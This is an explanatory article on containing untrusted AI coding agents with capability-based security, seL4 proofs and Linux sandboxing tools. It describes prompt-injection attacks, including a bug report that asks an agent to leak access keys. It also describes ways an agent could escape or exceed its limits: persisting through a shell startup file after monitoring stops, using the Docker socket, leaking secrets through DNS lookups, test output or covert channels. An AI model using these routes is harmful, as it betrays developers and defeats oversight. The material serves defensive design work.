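# Containing untrusted AI agents by starting them with no authority and granting capabilities explicitly

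## What authority a program has, and why AI agents are treated as untrusted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, for instance by editing files, running commands or sending network requests. In capability-based containment, the operator starts the agent with no access and grants it the specific rights its task needs, so containment does not rely on the agent behaving well. The method comes from operating-system research of the 1960s and 1970s. It addresses a problem that predates AI agents, which is that most programs run with far more power than their work requires.

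### Rights by account and rights by reference

On a mainstream operating system, a program gets its rights from the account that starts it. On Linux, each file has permission bits for its owner, members of its group and everybody else. When a program asks to open a file, the kernel (the privileged core of the operating system) checks whether those bits allow access for the program's user ID. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020), an introduction to a kernel that Heiser's group developed, points out that all programs with the same user ID therefore have the same rights. For example, a text editor and a newly downloaded game run by the same user can open the same files.

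A principal is anything that can act and hold rights, such as a user, a running program or an agent. Its authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through others that act for it. Ambient authority is the authority a program gets from the account it runs under and can use just by naming a resource.

Suppose a user wants a downloaded program to count the words in a file called report.txt. The user would usually pass the program the file's name, which carries no permission itself. When the program requests the file, the kernel opens it because the user's account is allowed to open it. If the program requested the user's private keys instead, the kernel would open those too, for the same reason.

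Alternatively, the user's command shell can open report.txt for reading and pass the open file to the program. The program receives a number that points to an entry in a table the kernel keeps for it. The entry records which file is open and that the program may only read it. The program cannot edit the table, so it cannot change its read access to write access, and a number it makes up matches no entry. An open file like this is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. On Linux, however, the program can normally still open other files by name, so passing it an open file protects nothing until something takes that power away.

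In seL4, the kernel that Heiser describes, a program can operate on an object that the kernel manages only by invoking a capability, and the kernel aborts any operation that the capability does not authorise. A user who distrusts a program can give it one capability to read the input and another to write the output, and the program can access nothing else. Heiser thinks Linux offers no clean way to do this, and he calls containers and similar mechanisms workarounds.

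The alternative to capabilities is the access control list, which is attached to an object and names the principals that may use it (Linux's permission bits are a crude version). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that set much of the field's vocabulary, contrasts these list-oriented systems with "ticket-oriented" ones, in which each principal holds a ticket for every object it may use. Both can record the same permissions, and an access list makes it easy to see who can reach a given file. But containing a program requires knowing everything it can reach. Its tickets show this directly, whereas with access lists somebody would have to search every object on the system.

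The word "capability" has two other uses. AI researchers use it in an unrelated sense, for what a model can do. Linux has a feature called capabilities, but as Heiser explains, these are closer to access lists for kinds of system call and don't refer to particular objects.

### Where the ideas come from

According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first capability-based computers, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966. They designed a hypothetical supervisor for computers that run many users' programs at once. Each running program had a list of capabilities, the C-list, and referred to objects by their position in that list. A program could also create a subordinate program, which the supervisor gave an empty C-list. The parent could then copy into that list only capabilities it held itself. One purpose was debugging, since a programmer could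 test a new and probably faulty procedure while keeping its mistakes away from everything else. Current proposals for AI agents use the same arrangement, with the agent in place of the faulty procedure.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience with early shared computers. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page that lays them out in *Principles*, lecture slides for a security course. The best-known principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or attack and shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused any given right.

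A second principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless there is a positive reason to allow it. This makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. If the designer forgets to permit something legitimate, the program fails and somebody complains, whereas forgetting to forbid something harmful goes unnoticed because everything keeps working. A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Shortcuts that reuse an earlier answer are therefore suspect, since the permission may have changed in the meantime.

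### The confused deputy

The standard example used to argue against ambient authority is an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years after the events, and called it a nearly true story with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues then altered the compiler to gather statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in SYSX. Ordinary users had no right to write there, so the company gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX, which also held the billing records. One day a user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to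 the operating system, which allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

It is hard to say which line of code was at fault. The compiler could not refuse file names in other directories, because people had good reasons to use them. It also could not refuse names in SYSX, since some users had legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when somebody else granted the licence.

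Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two authorities, one from the user and one from its licence, with no way to specify which to use for a particular write. A program in this position is a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks a right can trick the program into using its own. Tymshare tried to fix this by adding a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, which would have stopped this attack. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, some authorities did not concern files, and the changes spread through the system.

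In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. Each write would use one or the other. A user with no capability for the billing file could not get the compiler to write to it by typing its name.

Heiser retells the story with a modern compiler and a password file, and says that access lists cannot solve the problem. Readers may reasonably doubt the "cannot", because Hardy leaves the proof as an exercise and both men built capability systems. But there is good support for the weaker claim that when a deputy acts on a named resource under its own identity, safety depends on the deputy checking every request perfectly. The deputy is then part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Every such deputy adds to that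 base, and Heiser puts the Linux kernel alone at about 20 million lines of code, compared with about ten thousand for seL4.

### A model, a runtime and tools

The parts of an AI agent deserve very different amounts of trust. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model produces text. The runtime is the ordinary program around the model, and the tools are functions the runtime can call, for example to write a file or execute a shell command.

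The loop starts when the runtime gathers standing instructions, tool descriptions, stored memory and the user's request into one list of messages and sends it to the model. The model returns text. If the text has the form of a tool call, the runtime reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and appends the result to the list. It then sends the longer list back to the model, repeating the process until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a step limit. Pirch and colleagues describe general-purpose assistants and exclude coding agents from their case study on the grounds that vendors control them more tightly, but coding agents run the same kind of loop.

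Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in one repository (a project's folder of code and its history), run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal that colleagues review before the change joins the main code. The model only emits requests, such as to read a file or run the tests, and the runtime carries them out. Since the model affects the world only through these requests, a bad one can be stopped before the runtime acts on it.

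### Why a request may be hostile

The model receives everything it reads in one list of messages: the developer's request, the bug report, the source files and their comments, and the test output. On a public project, a stranger may have written the bug report. Nothing in the list reliably separates instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the agent's input data that the model follows as if it were an instruction. A bug report might end with a line telling the agent to include the developer's access keys in the pull request, "to help reproduce the error". The stranger has no right to the keys, but the agent does if it runs under the developer's account. The agent is then a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but a worse one, because the compiler had fixed code that somebody could inspect and repair.

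Telling the model to ignore such text helps only somewhat. Pirch and colleagues point out that written security guidance works only through the model, so later text can override it. All four of the widely used agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, add that filtering out every embedded instruction would break useful behaviour. An agent learns how to use a tool by reading its documentation, and an agent summarising one issue may do well to read a second issue that the first depends on. Whether a change of course is welcome depends on how large it is and where the text that prompted it came from, and agents have poor information about the text's source.

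Reliability is another problem. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. Attackers can also search for inputs that cause these failures, often without much technical skill. Several of the eleven real attacks they review hit coding agents, including Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. In the leak of Devin's secrets and one attack on Cursor, they find violations of least privilege and of secure information flow, which governs where data may travel.

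An agent can also do harm without an attacker. A model can misread the task and delete the wrong directory. It might also pursue an unintended aim it acquired in training. People disagree considerably about how likely that is, but a container can be designed without settling the question, because the runtime receives the same harmful request whatever caused it.

### What the enforcement layer decides

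The resulting threat model assumes that the AI model may request anything, in any order and however cleverly worded. Only the enforcement layer, the code outside the model that checks every action, determines which actions take effect. The trusted computing base therefore excludes the model but includes the enforcement layer and the operating system and hardware beneath it. Pirch and colleagues make the same division by comparing the model to an untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel and the tools to system calls.

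The layer must also sit where an action's effects can be identified. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is nearly useless because a click may scroll a page or make a purchase, so one project they discuss checks the resulting web requests instead. Coding agents are an easier case because most of what they do passes through files, processes and network connections, which operating systems have mediated for decades.

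Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Their examples of denial of use include disrupting a scheduling algorithm. An agent that leaks nothing can still take all the processor time on a machine, so the enforcement layer has to limit how much of each finite resource an agent can use, as well as what it can access.

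The developer's account has much more authority than the bug fix requires, and enforcement has to keep the excess from the agent. An agent that ran as the developer would have all of the account's authority, though products differ in how much they withhold by default.

| Resource | What the bug fix needs | What the developer's account adds |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One repository | Other repositories, private documents, login keys, saved cloud passwords, browser data |
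| Programs | The compiler and the test runner | Every installed program, and control over the developer's other running programs |
| Network | The code-hosting service, perhaps a source of software packages | Any internet address, and internal company services that the laptop can reach |
| Code-hosting account | One new branch and one pull request | Changes to every repository that the developer may alter |
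| Machine | Some minutes of processor time and a modest amount of memory | As much of both as the account may use, which is often nearly all |

This table understates the agent's authority, which also includes effects it can cause through other programs. For example, an agent using the developer's account can edit the startup file that the command shell runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. If the agent adds a command to that file, the command can run the next morning with the developer's full rights, after the agent has exited and any monitoring of it has stopped.

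## Why an agent that starts with nothing can reach only what it is given

In a capability system, an operator can draw a graph of who holds which capability and follow its arrows to work out in advance a limit on what an agent could cause. Under ambient authority, the operator can hardly list everything the agent could cause through other programs.

### How a program comes to hold a capability

Draw each program, file and service as a point, and each capability as an arrow from its holder to the object it refers to. A program can affect the rest of the system only by sending a message along one of its own arrows, for example to read a file or start a test run. The message can carry data, and it can carry copies of capabilities that the sender holds. There are then four ways to come to hold a capability:

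- Initial conditions: the program held the capability when the system started.
- Parenthood: a program that creates another program receives the only capability for it.
- Endowment: a new program starts with whichever of its creator's capabilities the creator chooses to give it.
- Introduction: if program A holds capabilities for B and C, A can send B a copy of its capability for C.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on what capability systems can enforce, sum up these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity."

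The proof is by induction. We sort the objects that exist at the start into groups, putting two objects in the same group if a chain of arrows joins them, whichever way the arrows point. We then show that no arrow ever runs from one group to another. This is true at the start because of how the groups were formed. Suppose it is true after some number of steps, and consider the next one. If a program creates another, the new program joins its creator's group. Its endowment consists of capabilities the creator already held, which all point inside the group. If A introduces B to C, then A already had arrows to both, so all three were in one group and the new arrow stays inside it. No other step adds an arrow, and removing arrows cannot join two groups. The claim therefore holds after every step, so an agent can never hold a capability for an object in another group, however capable its model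 is.

An agent that starts with no capabilities cannot send a message to ask for one. It has to wait until a program that can reach it sends it something.

On its own, this limit is too loose to be useful. The launcher that starts the coding agent acts for the developer, so it holds capabilities for much more than the bug fix needs. It also holds a capability for the agent, which puts the two in the same group, and the proof doesn't rule out the launcher handing everything over. The launcher's code prevents that. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish a bound based only on the arrangement of capabilities, which holds even if every program is hostile, from a tighter bound that also uses the known behaviour of some programs. An operator can rely on the launcher's behaviour, since the launcher is part of the trusted computing base, but should assume nothing about the agent's.

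In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that a designer can choose rules for changing permissions that make it undecidable what an agent can reach. Miller and Shapiro say that people often misread this result as meaning that nobody can compute limits on an agent's reach. Researchers have since proved that the question is decidable in at least three protection systems.

### A worked example

Suppose the launcher gives the coding agent two capabilities, one to read and write the repository and one to start the test runner. The test runner can read the repository and fetch software from a package mirror, a server with copies of public packages. Elsewhere in the company, a deployment program holds a cloud key, a credential for the company's cloud account. The developer's mailbox is in that account. (The pull request is left out to keep the graph small.)

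The calculation should assume the worst of every program the operator does not trust. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* models such a program as one that may send any capability it holds through any other, at any time, and that keeps every capability it receives, including one for the sender. The test runner must count as untrusted even if its developers are honest, because it runs the project's tests, which the agent can edit. The repository and the mirror only store and return data, and the launcher grants nothing after the start.

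The agent holds capabilities for the repository and the test runner, so it can reach both. Because the test runner is untrusted, we assume the agent can also use the test runner's access to the package mirror. The repository and the mirror give access to nothing else, so the agent cannot reach the cloud key or the mailbox.

Suppose one test needs to upload a file, and a colleague gives the test runner the cloud key. The same calculation now includes the cloud key and the mailbox it gives access to, even though the agent's own list of capabilities has not changed.

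| Object | Does the agent hold a capability for it? | Can the agent reach it at launch? | Can the agent reach it after the careless grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test runner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Package mirror | No | Yes, through the test runner | Yes, through the test runner |
| Cloud key | No | No | Yes, through the test runner |
| Mailbox | No | No | Yes, through the test runner and the key |

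The agent could exploit this by writing a test that uses the key to fetch the developer's mail and prints the mail in the test output, which the agent reads. The test could also print the key itself, if the key is a string of characters. In Miller and Shapiro's model, only knowledge limits access to data, so any program that learns a private key can use it. From then on, the graph no longer records everyone who can use the key. Leaving the key with a small separate program that can only upload test files, and giving the test runner a capability for that program, would be safer.

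Arrows that point towards the agent can also extend what it can reach. If the developer's mail program could send the agent messages, an attacker who took over the mail program could send the agent a capability for the mailbox. The calculation must therefore include every untrusted program that can send messages to the agent, even if the agent holds no capability for that program.

### Permission and authority

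Miller and Shapiro contrast authority with permission, which covers only what a program may do to objects it can access directly. In their example, Alice may read a system's password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file, although the system's permissions still show that he has no access. An audit of the coding agent's permissions after the careless grant would likewise find nothing wrong. Miller and Shapiro note that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

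A program's authority can also be smaller than the arrows suggest. A chain of arrows still leads from the agent through the upload program to the cloud key, but the upload program's code lets the agent use the key in only one way. The operator can rely on this restriction only if that code is correct, so the upload program becomes part of the trusted computing base and should be short enough to inspect.

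How little authority a program needs depends on how users tell it what to act on. Miller and Shapiro point out that the Unix copying command cp needs all the user's authority over files because it receives file names as text, whereas cat can do the same job with only two files, which the shell has already opened. Similarly, an agent's tool that accepts any path or web address as text needs standing access to everything the text might name.

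### Checking a program before it starts

Programs rarely start with nothing. A test runner might come with libraries, settings and a connection to one of its vendor's services. Before running it on private code, a user needs to know whether it can send the code out.

EROS, a capability-based operating system, had a trusted system program for this called a constructor. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explains how it worked:

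1. The developer's linker, the tool that assembles a finished program, requests a new, empty constructor from a trusted server called the metaconstructor.
2. The linker installs in the constructor the capabilities that every new copy of the program should start with.
3. The linker seals the constructor, after which nobody can add more capabilities.
4. Before launching the program, a user asks the constructor whether a new copy would have any capability to the outside world except those the user provides.
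5. If the answer is no, the user supplies storage, processor time and any other capabilities the program should have, and the constructor creates the program.

The constructor can answer in constant time, however many capabilities the linker installed. The user also needs to know that the constructor is genuine, and can check this with the metaconstructor. The system gives every new account a capability to the metaconstructor. Shapiro admits that an attacker can defeat the check by getting a user to rely on both a fake metaconstructor and a fake constructor. He thinks this is hard unless the user's command shell is badly designed.

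In a mailing-list reply, Brunswick (2005) quotes Shapiro on what counts as harmless. A program may start with capabilities that are transitively read-only, meaning it can only read through them and through anything it obtains by using them, so it cannot use them to send data out. The user must grant any other capability. Brunswick asked how the system ensures that whatever lies behind a read-only capability does not record the requests it receives, which would leak information. Part of the answer is that a capability for sending messages to another program does not normally count as read-only.

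Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator. A customer who sees no wires coming out of the calculator can enter private figures without worrying that they will reach the manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers the calculator on its website instead, the customer cannot tell what it was already connected to. A coding agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers is partly like the website calculator. The operator can confine the runtime and tools, but the runtime sends source code to the model, and the operator has to trust the vendor with whatever the runtime sends.

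### What the seL4 proofs cover

*seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves a version of the reachability argument for the code of a working kernel. The proof is written in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step. An earlier proof had shown that seL4's C code follows its specification, so results about the specification also apply to the code.

The theorems are relative to a policy, which is another graph. Each point is a component, made up of some threads and their objects, and each arrow is a kind of authority, such as reading, writing, sending or receiving. Under the authority confinement theorem, if the authority in the system is within the policy now, it is still within the policy after the running component's next step. Applying the theorem at every step gives the same induction as before. The integrity theorem limits the running component's changes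 to those the policy allows.

Both theorems require a policy under which the running component does not have complete control over any other component and does not exchange capabilities with another component through messages. The second condition rules out introductions across component boundaries. One reason for this second condition is that, in seL4, a sender that puts a capability into another component's table can later remove capabilities from that table.

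Sewell and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications. The router is a large, untrusted copy of Linux that only ever has access to one of those networks, and the theorems limit what it can do. A small manager program creates and connects each router, so it has access to all the networks. The manager does not meet the conditions, and somebody has to verify its code separately. The same is true of a launcher that grants an agent new capabilities during a task.

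Later proofs added confidentiality, meaning that a component cannot learn another's information without permission. These proofs also depend on how the operator sets up the system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, isolated components must not have write access to each other, and confidentiality holds between the domains of a special scheduler but not between arbitrary threads. Heiser describes a tool that takes a description of the components and generates start-up code to grant the right capabilities. In January 2025 he reported that the proofs about this tool were incomplete and covered an older version.

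According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs also assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not information that leaks through timing.

Few people run coding agents on the hardware that the security proofs cover. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists completed integrity and confidentiality proofs for one 32-bit Arm board and one 64-bit RISC-V platform. On 64-bit Arm, the integrity proof is still in progress. The 64-bit x86 version, which many laptops and servers use, has a proof that the code matches its specification but no security proof. Proofs for the version of seL4 with scheduling contexts, which limit processor time,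 are also unfinished. A coding agent would probably need Linux for its compilers and other tools. seL4 could confine a virtual machine running Linux, but programs inside that machine would have ambient authority over whatever it contains.

The foundation reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was finished. It has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. The project is reporting on its own work, but these results are roughly what one would expect if the proofs were sound. They suggest that a tester should start with the unverified parts.

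### The claims that capabilities cannot confine or revoke

Several security researchers have argued that capability systems cannot provide these guarantees. Karger wrote that such systems have a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", the problem of stopping a program from leaking what its user gives it. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that capabilities cannot feasibly be revoked if they are unforgeable references. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) collects these claims and replies to them.

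The most influential argument came from Boebert in 1984. He considered a system with two security levels, in which a program may not read data above its level or write data below it. The low program can read and write a low segment of memory, and the high program can only read it. In Boebert's attack, the low program copies its write capability for the segment into the segment itself. The high program reads the capability and uses it to write secrets into the segment, where the low program can read them.

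Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the system Boebert described. But the attack works only if a program that can write data into a segment can also write capabilities there. Most capability systems store data and capabilities separately and require different rights for each. If no right to read or write capabilities crosses between the levels, no capability can cross either. The low program can still copy its capability into the low segment, but the high program can read only data there, so it cannot take the capability out. Heiser says the attack does not work on seL4, because the kernel implements and protects the capabilities. Miller and Shapiro also quote Boebert as later calling his paper "no more than an offhand remark."

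Wallach and colleagues raised a different objection in a paper on Java. Two programs that can exchange references can share their capabilities without involving the system, so every program that holds a capability must be trusted to protect it. This is why the careless grant to the test runner was so damaging. The objection applies only to programs that can exchange references, though, and the operator decides which programs can communicate.

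The critics are right that, in the basic model, nobody can revoke a capability by taking it out of another program's list. Redell described a way around this in 1974. The owner hands out a capability for an intermediate program that forwards requests, and later stops that program from forwarding them. The recipient keeps a capability that no longer does anything, and so does anyone the recipient passed it to.

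Redell's method has drawbacks. The forwarding program has to work correctly, and Murray found that some standard patterns for restricting access lose their security properties when moved from a single-threaded language to an operating system where programs run at the same time. Auditing is also harder. Karger and Herbert wanted a security officer to be able to list everyone with access to a compromised file, but a list of direct permissions leaves out people who reach the file through a forwarder. Miller and Shapiro conclude that the officer has to take the behaviour of programs into account, which is reasonable but takes more work than reading a list.

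Miller and colleagues use the term "object-capability system" for a system that follows the graph rules. In such a system, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach. They trace much of the disagreement to the idea that a capability is like a key. The owner of a key can copy it and give the copy to anyone, and the locksmith cannot get the copies back. If capabilities worked this way, nobody could confine or revoke them.

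Many credentials that agents use today are more like keys. *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), a mailing-list exchange, discusses capability systems built on random strings, such as the OAuth tokens that many web services accept. Anyone who reads such a string can copy it wherever they can send text. The old objections therefore apply to a coding agent that can read its own access token for the code-hosting service. They are much weaker if the runtime keeps the token and adds it to approved requests after those requests leave the agent.

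### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four premises, and an attacker who breaks any one of them can get past the limit.

No program can forge a reference. If an agent could make a working capability by guessing a number or editing the kernel's table, it could add arrows that none of the four steps had created.

The enforcement layer checks every action. Suppose the agent's file tool checks capabilities but its shell tool runs commands under the developer's account. The graph would then leave out everything the agent can do through the shell.

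The trusted computing base works correctly. That base includes the kernel, the hardware, the launcher, and any program whose limited behavior the operator relied on when working out what the agent can reach, such as the one that uploads test files.

The argument assumes that no other channel exists. The arrows cover only the communication that the system provides for, but two programs on one processor can also signal to each other by varying how busy they keep it. This is a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant for communication. In the exchange with Brunswick, Shapiro accepts that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely, but he maintains that capabilities can still be confined because a program cannot send one over a covert channel. A program that holds a capability could use it on behalf of somebody who signals to it, but this stops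 once the operator kills that program. The coding agent might therefore leak the repository's contents through a covert channel, but it could not acquire a capability for the mailbox that way. A cloud key stored as text does not have this protection, because a program that can read the key can signal it one bit at a time.

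## Removing the authority an agent would otherwise inherit

On Linux and macOS, a new process starts with a copy of its parent's user ID, environment variables and open files. An operator who wants an agent to start with no authority has to remove all of this before the agent runs. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged 65 to be missing, most of them protections, and concluded that by default whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

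### What a launched process inherits

If the developer launched the bug-fixing agent from an ordinary terminal, it would inherit the following.

| Inherited authority | What the agent could do with it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read private documents and keys, edit startup files | Start from an empty file system and add only chosen directories |
| Environment variables | Read access tokens that the developer's shell exports | Clear the environment and set only the variables the task needs |
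| Stored credentials | Use saved cloud passwords, package-registry tokens or the system keychain | Hide the files, block the keychain service and keep any needed secret in a proxy |
| Open files and connections | Use anything the launcher had open | Close all except those the launcher means to pass on |
| Network and name lookup | Send data to any address, or hide data in the names it looks up | Start with no network and provide one exit through a proxy |
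| Local sockets | Ask other programs on the machine to act for it | Hide socket files, and separately block sockets that have no file |
| Processes | Start programs that outlast the task, interfere with the developer's other programs | Give the agent a private view of processes and stop everything in it at the end |
| Tools shown to the model | Call mail, calendar or cloud services that the developer once connected | Start with an empty tool list |

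Credentials turn up in more places than people expect. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell startup file exported twelve access keys, so every program started from that shell would inherit them. Another agent's credentials were all in a file that any process on the machine could read.

Local sockets, through which programs on the same machine exchange messages, are easy to overlook. The program that answers a message acts with its own rights rather than the sender's. Docker's background service, for example, usually runs as administrator and will start a container with the whole disk attached for anyone who can write to its socket. An agent that can write to this socket therefore controls the disk, no matter how few files it can open directly.

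An agent can also inherit authority from an old session. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all loaded a forged record in a saved session as a message from the user. They also found that sub-agents inherit the permissions of the agent that starts them. Starting an agent with no authority therefore requires a new session without saved memory, plug-ins or hooks (commands the runtime runs automatically at set moments).

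### Hiding everything, then adding back

An operator can either list what to hide from an agent or hide everything and add back what the task needs. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a runtime for coding agents that takes the first approach on macOS and comes closer to the second on Linux. The macOS profile allows everything by default, but blocks writing outside the agent's own directories and reading from a list of places where credentials are usually stored. On Linux, the runtime uses Bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the file system. It covers every home directory with an empty one, then adds back the agent's copy of the repository and read-only access to the compilers.

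A blocklist protects only the places someone thought to include. One of Zhao's tests keeps a key in a directory named custom_vault, to represent a location nobody would predict. The macOS profile blocks the directory because that exact name is on its list. On Linux the key is absent whatever the directory is called. But the Linux version leaves the rest of the disk readable, so the agent might still be able to read a password in a system-wide settings file. It would be safer to start from an empty root directory and add the compiler, its libraries and the repository.

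Even a process that starts with no authority needs its own code and libraries, some memory and processor time, and a connection to the enforcement layer so that it can make requests. The operator should count anything beyond this as a grant.

On Linux, a launcher can build the empty state in five steps:

1. Outside the sandbox, the launcher copies the repository and starts a proxy, a program that forwards approved network requests.
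2. It creates a child process, closes the files the child inherited and clears the child's environment.
3. It gives the child new namespaces, which are private views of files, processes and the network, and adds the chosen directories.
4. It restricts which system calls the child may make. Linux does not let a process lift such restrictions later, and every program the child starts inherits them.
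5. Once the proxy and any supervising process are ready, the child starts the agent.

A new network namespace has no route out, not even to the proxy, so Aegis OS relays requests to the proxy through a local socket. Other agents' sockets are still visible on the shared disk, so each connection must present a random token that belongs to its own sandbox. The proxy should also do the domain name lookups. Otherwise the agent could leak a secret by looking up a name that contains it, because the query would reach whoever runs that domain.

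### Checking that nothing is left

Before starting the model, the launcher can run a script inside the finished sandbox. The script should try to:

- print every environment variable and list every open file;
- read and change a harmless test file that the operator placed in the developer's home directory;
- look up an outside name, and connect to an outside address without using the proxy;
- connect to each local socket that exists on the machine;
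- list the developer's other processes and send one of them a signal;
- list the tools that the runtime will show to the model.

Anthropic recommends a small version of this for Claude Code, trying to create a file in the home directory from inside the sandbox. The script should also confirm that permitted actions work. An early Linux version of Aegis OS passed some of Zhao's security tests only because it accidentally hid the agent's whole workspace.

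The operator has to repeat the attempts through every tool. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the file tool refused a write, but the same write succeeded when the agent used the shell. A script can also miss whatever its author forgot to include, so the operator should list the sandbox's directories and connections from outside and compare the script's results with that list.

### Where to enforce the limits

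On a capability microkernel such as seL4, a new program holds no capabilities until its creator supplies some, so there is little to remove. The kernel controls which objects a program can use, but not what a file server does with a request that the program was allowed to send. The main drawback is compatibility. The agent's tools need Linux, so the operator would still have to remove the inherited authority from a Linux virtual machine by the methods above.

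WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly module lists the outside functions it needs, called imports, and can call only those the host program supplies. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) uses this restriction to replace a weaker check that scanned a program's code for forbidden modules. A program could evade this scan by assembling the name of a networking module from two harmless pieces of text while running. In the WebAssembly version, a loader rejects any module with an import that is not on an approved list, which excludes networking.

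*Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) applies the same idea to programs that a model writes. Each program can reach the outside world only through one function, which calls a named web service. Each call must be marked as reading or changing data. WebAssembly restricts only which functions a module can call, so a host that supplies a function for opening any file gives the module access to every file. Many existing tools would also need porting to WebAssembly. It therefore suits small tools and generated scripts, but not a project's whole compiler and test suite. Many runtimes can also stop a module that runs too long.

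*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) confines ordinary Linux programs without requiring administrator rights. It combines three kernel features. Landlock limits which files a process can read or write, which TCP ports it can use, and some communication with other processes. A seccomp filter blocks system calls that Landlock does not cover. The third feature is used when a decision depends on the details of a call, such as the address a program is trying to reach. The kernel pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox.

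To avoid a race, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address from the program's memory once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it only approved the address and let the call continue, the kernel would read the memory again, and another thread could have swapped in a different address by then.

Sandlock can also tighten its limits during a run, for example by cutting off the network when installation ends and the tests begin. It can split a task into stages with different rights, so that the stage reading private data has no network access. It can restrict the address of an encrypted web request, but it can restrict the page or method only if the program accepts a certificate from the sandbox. Python, make, node and pytest ran unmodified once Wang and Zheng granted them temporary directories. Sandlock will not run on Linux versions older than 6.12. It depends on the host's kernel,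 so Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when hostile users share a computer.

An ordinary container, such as Docker's, shares the host's kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host to intercept the container's system calls. A small virtual machine, such as Firecracker's, has its own kernel and relies on the processor to separate it from the host. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) rates both designs as more secure than Docker, partly because it counts 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years and only one in gVisor. gVisor is newer and has fewer users, so the count may overstate the difference. Neither design restricts the agent's access to files the operator places inside the container or virtual machine. If the operator copies in the developer's home directory, the agent can read all of it.

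A gateway receives the model's tool calls and decides whether to carry them out. Its rules can be specific to the task, such as allowing one pull request in one repository, whereas a kernel handles only connections and bytes. But the gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Zhao says the guarantees of Aegis OS hold only if the operator disables or intercepts the coding agent's built-in shell and file tools. The gateway should also run as a separate process. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file checks ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled input, so an attacker who took over that code could skip the checks.

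| Layer | What it does not control | Measured overhead and test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability microkernel | What a server does with permitted requests | The agent systems compared here all run on other kernels, so they give no figure |
| WebAssembly | What the host's functions do | 39–42 µs to verify a module, across four modules (McCann) |
| Unprivileged Linux restrictions | Faults in the host's kernel, contents of encrypted requests | About 5 ms per command (median of 20 runs of a trivial program), and about 35 µs per small network exchange when the supervisor checks it, on a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18 (Wang and Zheng) |
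| Container with gVisor | Anything the operator puts inside | About 2–5 ms per new TCP connection and 20–40% on sequential file reads, for one company's production agents (Maiti) |
| Small virtual machine | Anything the operator puts inside | Roughly 100 ms to start Firecracker, a comparison figure without a benchmark of its own (Wang and Zheng) |
| Tool gateway | Actions that bypass it | 0.18 ms per file-read call (mean of 200) on an Apple Silicon workstation (Zhao) |

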